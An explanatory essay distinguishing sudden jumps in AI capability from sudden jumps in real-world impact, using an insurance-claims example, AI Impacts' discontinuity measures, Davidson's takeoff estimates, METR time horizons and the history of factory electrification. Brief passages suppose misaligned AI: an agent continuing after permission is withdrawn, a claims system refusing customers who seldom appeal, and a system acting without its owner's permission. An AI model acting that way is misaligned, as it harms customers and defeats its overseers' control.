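# Capability Discontinuity and Impact Discontinuity in Advanced AI

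## From a new AI capability to a change in the world

Advanced AI may bring two kinds of sudden change, which arguments about its future often conflate. A discontinuity is, roughly, a jump well above what the past trend would predict. A capability discontinuity is such a jump in what AI systems can do when given a task, whether or not anyone uses them for it. An impact discontinuity is such a jump in how much they change a stated domain, such as economic output, research, security or politics.

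AI capability can improve a lot while its impact barely changes. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). For most of that year, users could have selected these models with one click in a menu. Use rose steeply once OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that picks the model automatically.

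Between a capability and its impact lies a series of steps, and people outside the AI company have to take most of them.

### An AI that drafts insurance decisions

Suppose an AI developer trains a model that can handle home insurance claims for water damage. It reads the photographs, the plumber's report and the policy, then drafts a decision to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence, with an amount and a letter to the customer. The developer's researchers test it on 2,000 old claims and find its drafts as good as those of experienced claims handlers. The capability now exists, but it has not yet saved insurers any time or affected any customers.

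A software company next has to turn the model into a product. Its engineers connect the model to insurers' records, build a screen that shows the draft beside the evidence, and keep a log for the auditors. They also look for rare errors that a good average score can hide, such as misreading an exclusion for pipes that burst in an empty house. Test results are a poor guide to whether the product will be useful. Narayanan uses the bar exam as an example in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*. AI can pass the exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

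A new product can matter a great deal even when the underlying model stays much the same. Before ChatGPT, people had to write a Python program or use a website called the Playground to access OpenAI's models. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) counts ChatGPT as a follow-on innovation because its chat window let people use the models who would never have written a program to do so.

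The next step is deployment, which means making a capability available to users. In the example, this may take an afternoon. The software company switches the product on, and any insurer with a contract can log in. Earlier technologies reached people more gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that households in the 1990s waited for the price of a computer to fall and meanwhile learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house, so they had some practice by the time they bought a connection. With today's AI tools, people get access before they start learning to use them.

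Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Here the head of claims has to want the product, the lawyers and the security team have to accept it, and somebody has to find the budget. The handlers also decide whether to use it, since they can ignore the drafts and write their own letters.

According to Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, holds that existing insurance law applies whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision. An insurer therefore cannot pass its legal duties to the software company. Regulators are still working out how to inspect such systems. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* gives a timetable in which officials from the pilot states meet monthly from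 March to September 2026 to share progress on a tool for examining insurers' AI, with formal approval planned for November.

At the first few insurers, handlers now do their old job but get a first draft faster. Reorganising the work would be a bigger change. Managers might let the system settle small claims within minutes and move handlers to the disputed ones. They would then need a unit to hear appeals and a new way to train juniors, who used to learn on small claims. Repair firms would have to take instructions on the day of the leak, and a court might have to rule on who is responsible for a wrongful refusal. An insurer's management can order some of these changes, but others require several parties to coordinate, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as much less predictable than the habits of individual users. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century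 technology although the disadvantages of not modernising it are plain.

Diffusion is the process in which use of a technology spreads and deepens and people reorganise work around it. National statistics would change only late in this process, and only if the technology lets people get more done for the same cost. Baily and colleagues distinguish performance in this economic sense from performance on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

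Some arithmetic shows why a widely used technology may barely register. Narayanan cites an early estimate that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They used it, however, for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI raises output by a quarter in those hours, the gain for the whole economy is

0.25 × 0.5% = 0.125% at the low end, and 0.25 × 3.5% = 0.875% at the high end,

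which is the range that his slides give for the rise in labour productivity (output per hour of work). The headline share of users does not enter the sum at all. What counts is how many hours people spend with the tool and how much more they produce in them.

### Where the stages come from

The division of this chain into stages comes from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which began in rural sociology and which the sociologist Everett Rogers popularized in a 1962 book. In a later edition of that book, *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) describes imitation as central to diffusion, with potential adopters copying people in their network who have already adopted. The head of claims at a cautious insurer, for example, may care less about the developer's test scores than about what a rival insurer has done.

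Rogers also divided the decision to adopt into phases. A medical article, *Reflections on the implementation of the Italian guidelines on comprehensive geriatric assesment*, lists them as knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. Confirmation matters because an adopter who hears bad reports can still reverse the decision, as when an insurer signs a contract in spring and cancels it in autumn.

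Narayanan and Kapoor apply the theory to AI, starting from the familiar sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the sequence with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that runs on the model (innovation), and many law firms taking up the tool (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor then divide diffusion into early adoption, in which individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, in which organisations, laws and norms later change. Narayanan pairs each stage with an example from software and the kind of evidence that records it.

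| Stage | Narayanan's example | Counterpart in insurance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | The model drafts sound decisions on old claims | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A software company builds and deploys a claims product | Uplift studies, which measure how much a tool improves people's work |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Some insurers buy the product and handlers start to use it | Surveys |
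| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Insurers reorganise claims work, and rules change with it | Economic indicators |

In practice, the order is less strict than a table makes it look. Narayanan describes a feedback loop in which adoption drives further innovation, because AI has to learn some things by doing them. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades. In the insurance case, the software company would use handlers' corrections to improve the product before the next insurer bought it.

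Many disagreements about how far AI has spread arise because people treat evidence about one stage as evidence about another. The US Census Bureau found that roughly 17% of firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences in the samples. The Census Bureau surveys a representative 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small or medium-sized, while McKinsey's responses come mainly from large corporations. Even an accurate count of adopters doesn't measure how much they use AI. In a Gallup poll from the end of 2025, half of US workers had used AI at work and 13% used it daily.

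The same problem appears within a single profession. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, including those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### General-purpose technologies

A product for processing claims would never show up in a country's productivity figures on its own. The language model it runs on might, because it can also help programmers, nurses and tax offices. Economists call a technology general-purpose when many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it makes further inventions worthwhile. Electricity is the standard example.

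An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while it spreads, and the effect fades once everyone who wants it has it. A general-purpose technology raises growth repeatedly, because each improvement in the core technology makes possible new products and ways of working, which then have to spread too. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, though they call its effect on labour productivity uncertain so far. The OECD reached much the same view in 2025 and warned that the productivity gains may not come at once.

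### Agents, AGI, autonomy and misalignment

In the example, the model drafts and a person decides, but AI systems increasingly carry out the steps themselves. Baily and colleagues contrast tool-based AI, which answers carefully worded requests, with AI agents, which work out their own strategy for a broad goal and adjust it as circumstances change. Insurance regulators now make a similar distinction in meeting papers of the NAIC (2026), which separate predictive AI, which might score or flag a claim, from generative AI, which produces something new, such as a letter. The papers also discuss a further move towards systems that act. An agent could ask the customer for a missing photograph, check the answer against the policy and send the payment. *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield, 2026) reports that Chris Newman, chief executive of the insurance standards body ACORD, thinks insurers are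 only beginning to look towards agents as their next phase.

Three further terms describe different properties of an AI system, and a system may have one without the others:

- Autonomous AI pursues long tasks without a person directing each step. Its owner may have approved this, as when an insurer leaves an agent to settle claims overnight. The term also covers an agent that carries on after the insurer has withdrawn permission.
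- Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. An insurer may want correct decisions, while training has left the system aiming to close files quickly, so that it refuses the customers who seldom appeal. A simple drafting tool can have this fault as well as an agent.
- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work about as well as human professionals. It is a level of capability, so an AGI that nobody outside its developer's offices had used might so far have had very little impact. Other writers draw the line elsewhere, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI even after someone had built it.

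### Why the interval matters

The delay between a capability and its impact gives people time to adapt, regulate and correct mistakes. Suppose the claims model underpays customers who write poor English because it learned from the past decisions of handlers who did the same. If one insurer uses it for six months, a complaints officer or a regulator has a fair chance of noticing, and the software company can fix the fault before other insurers buy the model. If forty insurers adopt it in the same month, the fault reaches all their customers before anyone has noticed it.

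We cannot tell from the pace of capability alone which of these will happen. A large jump in the quality of drafts changes little while the law requires a handler to check and sign every one. But a regulator might allow automatic payment once a system makes fewer than one serious error in a thousand claims. A model that improves by a small, steady amount each quarter could then meet that standard without any jump in capability, and prompt every insurer that had been waiting to adopt it at once.

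Narayanan and Kapoor think the length of the chain gives individuals, companies and governments "many points of leverage" over what AI does. They would therefore put more effort into the stage at which people start to use AI and worry less about how fast developers improve it. They also think that social effects are harder to foresee than technical ones. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, published predictions for the years to 2026. By their account, his technical predictions were strikingly accurate, but his predictions about society mostly missed even the direction of change, as he conceded. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have to respond to many effects as they appear, and a short interval between capability and impact would leave them little time to do so.

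One can accept these distinctions and still reject the outlook that Narayanan and Kapoor build on them. In the LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology*, a critic agrees that benchmarks can mislead, that capable systems may be unreliable and that diffusion is slow where safety is at stake, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The insurance story also assumes that every step requires someone to build, buy or approve something, whereas a misaligned system might act without its owner's permission.

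## Two kinds of discontinuity and how to measure them

Whether a change counts as sudden depends on what people had reason to expect beforehand. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, takes the extrapolated past trend as the expectation. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which progress arrived early. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate and took only five, so

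size = (800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years.

If a quantity grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works on its logarithm. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals more than 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it, which is a matter of judgement.

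### Jumps in past technologies

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. According to Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts, the weight of explosive needed to destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. AI Impacts now estimates that this jump in energy per unit of weight equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

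Other famous advances do not qualify. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though the contest had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. The rating of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever jumping ten years ahead of its trend.

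*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and reports ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The share for technology in general is probably much lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large discontinuities are rare and that no argument for expecting one in AI is convincing so far, but it treats the question as open.

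### Jumps and steep slopes

A trend can also become steeper, which is different from a jump. Aircraft speed records did both at once. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by about 16 mph a year, so the jump was about 300 mph. Afterwards the record rose by 129 mph a year. This steeper slope kept widening the gap over the old trend, adding another 300 mph in less than three years.

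Some people expect AI to transform the world quickly without a sudden jump in capability. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the debate about AI risk, separates three questions: whether capability will jump at around human level; whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress is almost vertical; and how fast the economy will then grow. By its account, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both expect an explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still thinks the economy could start doubling every few weeks or months.

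### Davidson's two takeoffs

In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy distinguished "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on a particular domain grows in that period. It depends much more on deployment decisions and on bottlenecks, the steps that limit a whole process however fast the others become.

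Davidson measured capabilities takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to when it could readily automate 100% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2022. This is a measure of capability because it counts the tasks AI could automate, whether or not firms have automated them. If a developer finishes a system able to do all of a bookkeeper's work, bookkeeping counts in full from that day, even if every firm still employs its bookkeepers.

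"Readily" is less precise. Davidson meant tasks that AI could take over with only small changes to how people organise the work. Handing over a fifth of somebody's job is hard because the tasks are interdependent and one person holds the context for all of them. Companies have usually needed years of restructuring before they could automate part of a process. A stricter reading of "readily" puts the 20% milestone later and makes the takeoff look shorter, so the measure depends slightly on conditions outside the laboratory.

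His median guess for this interval was about three years. He put the chance that it would last less than three months at roughly 10%, less than a year at 25% and less than ten years at 80%. For impact, he guessed that it would take about ten years to go from AI actually deployed in 20% of economic tasks to AI deployed in more than 95%, provided that the AI was aligned. New technologies had typically needed decades to affect output, the workers and organisations it threatened would try to block it, and people would be slow to hand over important decisions. (For misaligned AI he expected impact to be faster than capability.)

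Davidson held these views tentatively. He noted, for example, that a developer might keep its best models internal to speed up its own research and then release far stronger ones all at once, which would make the impact very abrupt. The numbers are also one forecaster's judgement from 2023, when he thought AI could not readily automate even 1% of tasks.

A fast takeoff does not require a jump in capability. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" to train as the 20% system, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year in between, and thought a hundredfold was possible. Growing by a factor of 10,000 would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. Even assuming no sudden breaks in progress, he gave a 15% chance to a takeoff of less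 than a year.

### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose that AI's impact on some trade is the share of its tasks that AI actually performs, and that this equals capability (the share AI could perform) multiplied by adoption (the share of firms using it):

impact = capability × adoption.

In the first scenario, capability goes from 0 to 100% in a day. Adoption then follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that is common when a technology spreads, and takes 20 years to get from 10% of firms to 90%. On such a curve the odds of adoption, meaning adopters divided by non-adopters, grow at a constant rate k. They have to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, in 20 years, so

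k = ln(81) / 20 ≈ 0.22 per year.

A logistic curve is steepest at the halfway point, where its slope is k/4, or about 5.5 percentage points a year. Impact never grows faster than that, even though capability arrived extremely suddenly. If 1% of firms adopt immediately, the halfway point comes almost 21 years after the breakthrough.

In the second scenario, capability grows by a steady 10 points a year. No firm adopts the AI until it can do everything, perhaps because a half-capable system would still need a full-time employee beside it. Every firm then adopts it within a year.

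| Year | Sudden capability | Resulting impact | Gradual capability | Resulting impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 3% | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

In the gradual scenario, someone who watched only the trade would see no change for ten years and then a complete change within a year. In the sudden scenario, they would see a slow change lasting most of a career.

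The gradual scenario also shows a weakness in measuring jumps by years of past progress. Impact had been flat at zero, so the past rate of progress is zero and any jump counts as infinitely large. AI Impacts excludes such cases, because otherwise the first scooter of any new brand would count as an infinite jump in the number of those scooters. It looks instead at a broader measure that people were already tracking. If AI's arrival in the trade matters, a measure such as the trade's output per worker, which was never zero, should jump too.

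### Four combinations

Capability and impact can each be sudden or gradual, which gives four combinations. Real cases seldom fit them neatly.

Penicillin gave doctors a powerful new treatment for syphilis, yet US deaths from the disease show no jump of ten years' progress or more between 1916 and 2015. AI Impacts also looked briefly at how well syphilis treatments worked and what they cost, and saw no large jump there either, though it did not study this closely enough to be confident. If earlier treatments were already improving, penicillin may be an example of gradual change in both capability and impact, rather than a sudden capability with a gradual impact.

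Self-driving cars could combine gradual capability with sudden impact. Regulators might not allow a car to drive itself until it was safe in all circumstances. By then, as AI Impacts points out, it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety would leap once such cars became common. But whether the leap is sudden depends largely on how quickly they become common. If owners replace their cars over fifteen years, cyclists become a little safer each year, and the leap appears only when a self-driving car is compared with a human-driven one.

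Nuclear weapons are the natural candidate for a sudden jump in both capability and impact, since the United States destroyed two Japanese cities within a month of the first test. But how sudden the impact was depends on how it is measured. The damage one aircraft could do certainly jumped in 1945. Yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though on weak evidence, so a military planner with a fixed budget and plenty of aircraft might at first have gained much less.

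The remaining case is gradual capability with gradual impact, and even an intelligence explosion could belong here. If AI improves AI research, each step comes only slightly faster than the last. AI Impacts accepts that this would "not strictly" be a discontinuity, but adds that growth could speed up so much that the difference would hardly matter to people living through it. Impact inside the AI companies might keep pace with capability throughout, with neither leaving its trend.

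### The choice of metric and domain

Even for a single machine, the measured size of a discontinuity can depend on the curve used for the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if we assume that ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we assume hyperbolic growth, which accelerates faster. AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships, another choice that someone else might make differently.

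Jumps were also much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower, from product performance, which is closer to what the product is for, such as the cotton one person can clean in a day. Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends in product features and in none of the six trends in product performance. Among eight trends of rarer types, which include measures of whole industries and of society, one had a large jump. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the results fit the idea that a striking advance in one property often does little to improve how well a technology serves its purpose. They are a reason not to infer an impact discontinuity from a record benchmark score.

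The choice of domain affects the result in a similar way. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. When he measured takeoff from the point where AI could do 20% of the tasks in AI research, instead of 20% of all cognitive tasks, to the point where it could do all of that research, his estimated chance of a takeoff shorter than three years fell from about 50% to about 30%. It fell only because the measurement started earlier, when AI was improving more slowly. Measures of impact also need to specify a domain, since gross domestic product can stay on trend while software security, for example, changes within months.

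### Is recent AI progress a discontinuity?

The most closely watched measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then give the same tasks to an AI and fit a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original version of the curve as

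log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and α and β are numbers fitted for each AI. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. There the left side is zero, so the horizon equals 2 to the power α/β. GPT-4's, for example, is about four minutes.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. An AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

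METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up to every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

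We can measure this change in years of earlier progress. Doubling every 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, or about tenfold growth. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the same growth would have taken 23 months. Each year of recent progress therefore equals almost two years at the old pace, and AI moves about 11 months further ahead of its old trend every year. This is a large change in slope, but far smaller than a single jump of ten years.

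To count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, a single new model would have to be ten years, or 17 doublings, ahead of the seven-month doubling trend. If the trend predicted a five-hour horizon, the model's horizon would have to exceed three centuries of full-time work. Because the standard is measured in years of progress, it is very hard to meet when the trend is fast. AI progress can therefore be "continuous" in this sense and still bring changes that institutions cannot keep up with. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses a looser definition, which could include a period of much faster improvement than the old trend implied, if it were large and sudden enough. A halving of the doubling time comes closer to meeting this definition.

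Individual releases are harder to judge because the estimates are so noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. That is some six months ahead of the seven-month trend, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end there was hardly any progress, and at the high end the model was about two years early, which is still well short of ten years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, likewise saw somewhat faster progress in the first part of 2025 but no very large jumps, although developers had greatly increased the computing power they used for training.

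A similar question has arisen about Anthropic's internal models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR reads this as a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) suggests that a one-off jump came with the larger Mythos models and that the slope then rose to 1.63 times its former value, but agrees that a jump alone would not fit the data. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes.

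*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this possible bias remains untested.

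Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth but question what a doubling means. In their analysis, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. An AI whose underlying skill improved at a constant rate would therefore show a jump in its measured horizon between two and 30 minutes.

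The tasks in METR's original set also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much other work. METR has found exponential trends in other domains too, but with horizons of very different lengths. Its November update added work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

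Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on the research tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. METR's measurements of its own tasks may still be right, but METR warns that those tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which usually involves other people and has no automatic test of success.

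## Why electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity

A US manufacturer probably first used electric motors to run machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power, but manufacturing productivity did not take off until about 1919. The productivity lag, the time from a technology's first use to a visible rise in output per unit of input, was about 36 years. Computers later had a long lag too. People who expect AI to affect the economy slowly often cite both cases, so it matters what caused the delays and whether the same causes apply to AI.

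### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used what engineers and factory owners wrote at the time to reconstruct the change. In 1880 a typical factory had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if workers had to carry half-finished goods back and forth across the building. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

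At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms from one motor in its basement. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the looms still ran off the old shafts.

In the 1890s the owners of some new factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement that engineers called group drive. One department could now work overtime without turning the shafts in all the others, and related machines could stand together. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. Yet fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so the saving came to at most

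0.25 × 3% = 0.75% of total cost.

The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and needed no shafts. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so a plant often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive, and it usually cost more to equip. But managers could now place machines in the order the work passed through them, and with no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts to any machine. The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that manufacturers could put up light, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to support the shafting. Materials moved through these buildings faster and with fewer interruptions.

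In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on switching to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 or 30%, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and a typical factory may well have gained less, but even a tenth of that increase would have been worth more than the coal.

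### A steady spread and a sudden surge

Motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. But David and Wright find that total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

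Electricity's share of factory power rose slightly faster in the decade before 1919 than in the decade after, so it cannot explain the timing of the productivity gains on its own. Factories had also changed how they used their motors. Devine concludes that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. Nobody collected statistics on this, so the conclusion rests on debates in engineering journals, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities.

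David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated during the surge in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. The exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the previous decade. Branches that electrified more tended to get more output from each unit of capital, and this link grew stronger during the 1920s. A few lucky inventions in separate industries would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

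The surge was abrupt as well as broad. Manufacturing productivity rose by 76% in the decade. At the old rate, taken generously as 1% a year, the same rise would have needed

ln(1.76) / ln(1.01) ≈ 57 years,

so by 1929 American factories were about 47 years ahead of their earlier trend. No single year had to be extraordinary, since an even pace meant just under six years of old progress every year. By AI Impacts' ten-year standard, someone with one figure per decade would see a moderate discontinuity, while someone with annual figures might see only a steeper slope.

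The change also looks smaller outside factories. Total factor productivity rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, in the whole private economy, and by only 14% on farms.

### What held electrification back

Old factories that still worked were one obstacle. Suppose an old steam-powered mill makes cloth for $90 a unit in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric mill would need only $75 for these, but another $20 a unit to pay for the building and machines, or $95 in total. The old mill's owner, who has already paid for it, would lose $5 a unit by switching. Someone building a new mill would choose electricity, because a new steam mill would cost $90 plus about the same $20. This is why electrification advanced mainly through new plants, and why the investment boom of the 1920s mattered so much. Some owners never rebuilt, and one shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts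 with electric motors in 1962.

Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. In 1909 manufacturers generated 64% of the power for their motors themselves, which small firms often could not afford to do. Steam turbines and alternating current then made it economical to produce power in large central stations and send it over long distances, and by 1919 manufacturers bought 57% of their motors' power from utilities. According to David and Wright, utilities also came largely under state rather than town regulation, which made it easier to build regional networks and attract investors. The real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially between 1914 and 1917.

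Even a manufacturer with cheap power and money for a new building had to work out how to use the motors. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product lines to individual motors, but a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as only a trend. Engineers also disagreed about layouts. In 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it was hard to choose between group drive and unit drive without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions. Some utilities tried to help manufacturers learn faster. Starting in 1905, Detroit Edison lent them motors, installed the motors for free, and provided the engineering advice needed to use them well.

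These obstacles partly depended on one another. Cheap power gave firms a reason to build new plants, and new plants gave toolmakers a market for redesigned machines. Such interdependence can prolong a delay and then make the change quick once enough of the obstacles are gone.

### Wages and the end of mass immigration

David and Wright warn against crediting the surge to technology alone. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans moved to the United States each year. The war interrupted this, and new laws in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. Relative to other prices, the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers who paid more became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. This suited electrified factories, where experienced and reliable workers were worth more because a stoppage at one point could hold up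 the rest of the line.

In the 1920s, output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together across industries. If high wages had merely pushed firms to buy more machines, output per unit of capital should have fallen as output per worker rose. David and Wright take the correlation as a sign that the new layouts and the new labour market reinforced each other. The correlation cannot show how much each contributed.

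British factories also electrified and British wages also jumped, but growth in manufacturing productivity rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that schooling partly explains why Britain gained less than the United States. American employers could hire large numbers of high-school graduates, who could learn new routines quickly, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and no comparable system had replaced them. The comparison is only rough, because British industry had also lost export markets and suffered from an overvalued pound.

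### Solow's paradox

Sixty years later, economists faced a similar puzzle over computers. In 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that total factor productivity in US private business outside farming grew by only 0.11% a year from 1988 to 1996, nearly two percentage points below its pace between 1950 and 1972.

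Two years after Solow's remark, David pointed out in *Computer and Dynamo* that someone in 1900 could have made the same complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. David and Wright later estimated that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through its factories at the start of the century, which suggests that computer adoption had barely begun when Solow looked for its effects.

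Economists had two other explanations. Some thought the statistics missed much of what computers did, such as letting customers book a flight by telephone at any hour. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, which were still too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth. David regards all three explanations as partly true but doubts that faulty measurement explains most of the slowdown in output per hour. The economy had been shifting towards industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance and construction, but he calculates that this shift accounts for at most 12% of the slowdown.

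Firms used computers much as they had first used electric motors. In the 1970s office suppliers sold machines designed for one task, such as word processing. The personal computer displaced these machines in the 1980s because it could do many tasks, though each business had to adapt it to its own work. Large companies kept their essential records on mainframes and often used their new personal computers as little more than replacements for terminals. Employees produced more reports, and better-looking ones, but the organisation of work changed little. The purchase price was only about a tenth of the cost of owning a computer, and much of the rest went on support, maintenance and learning.

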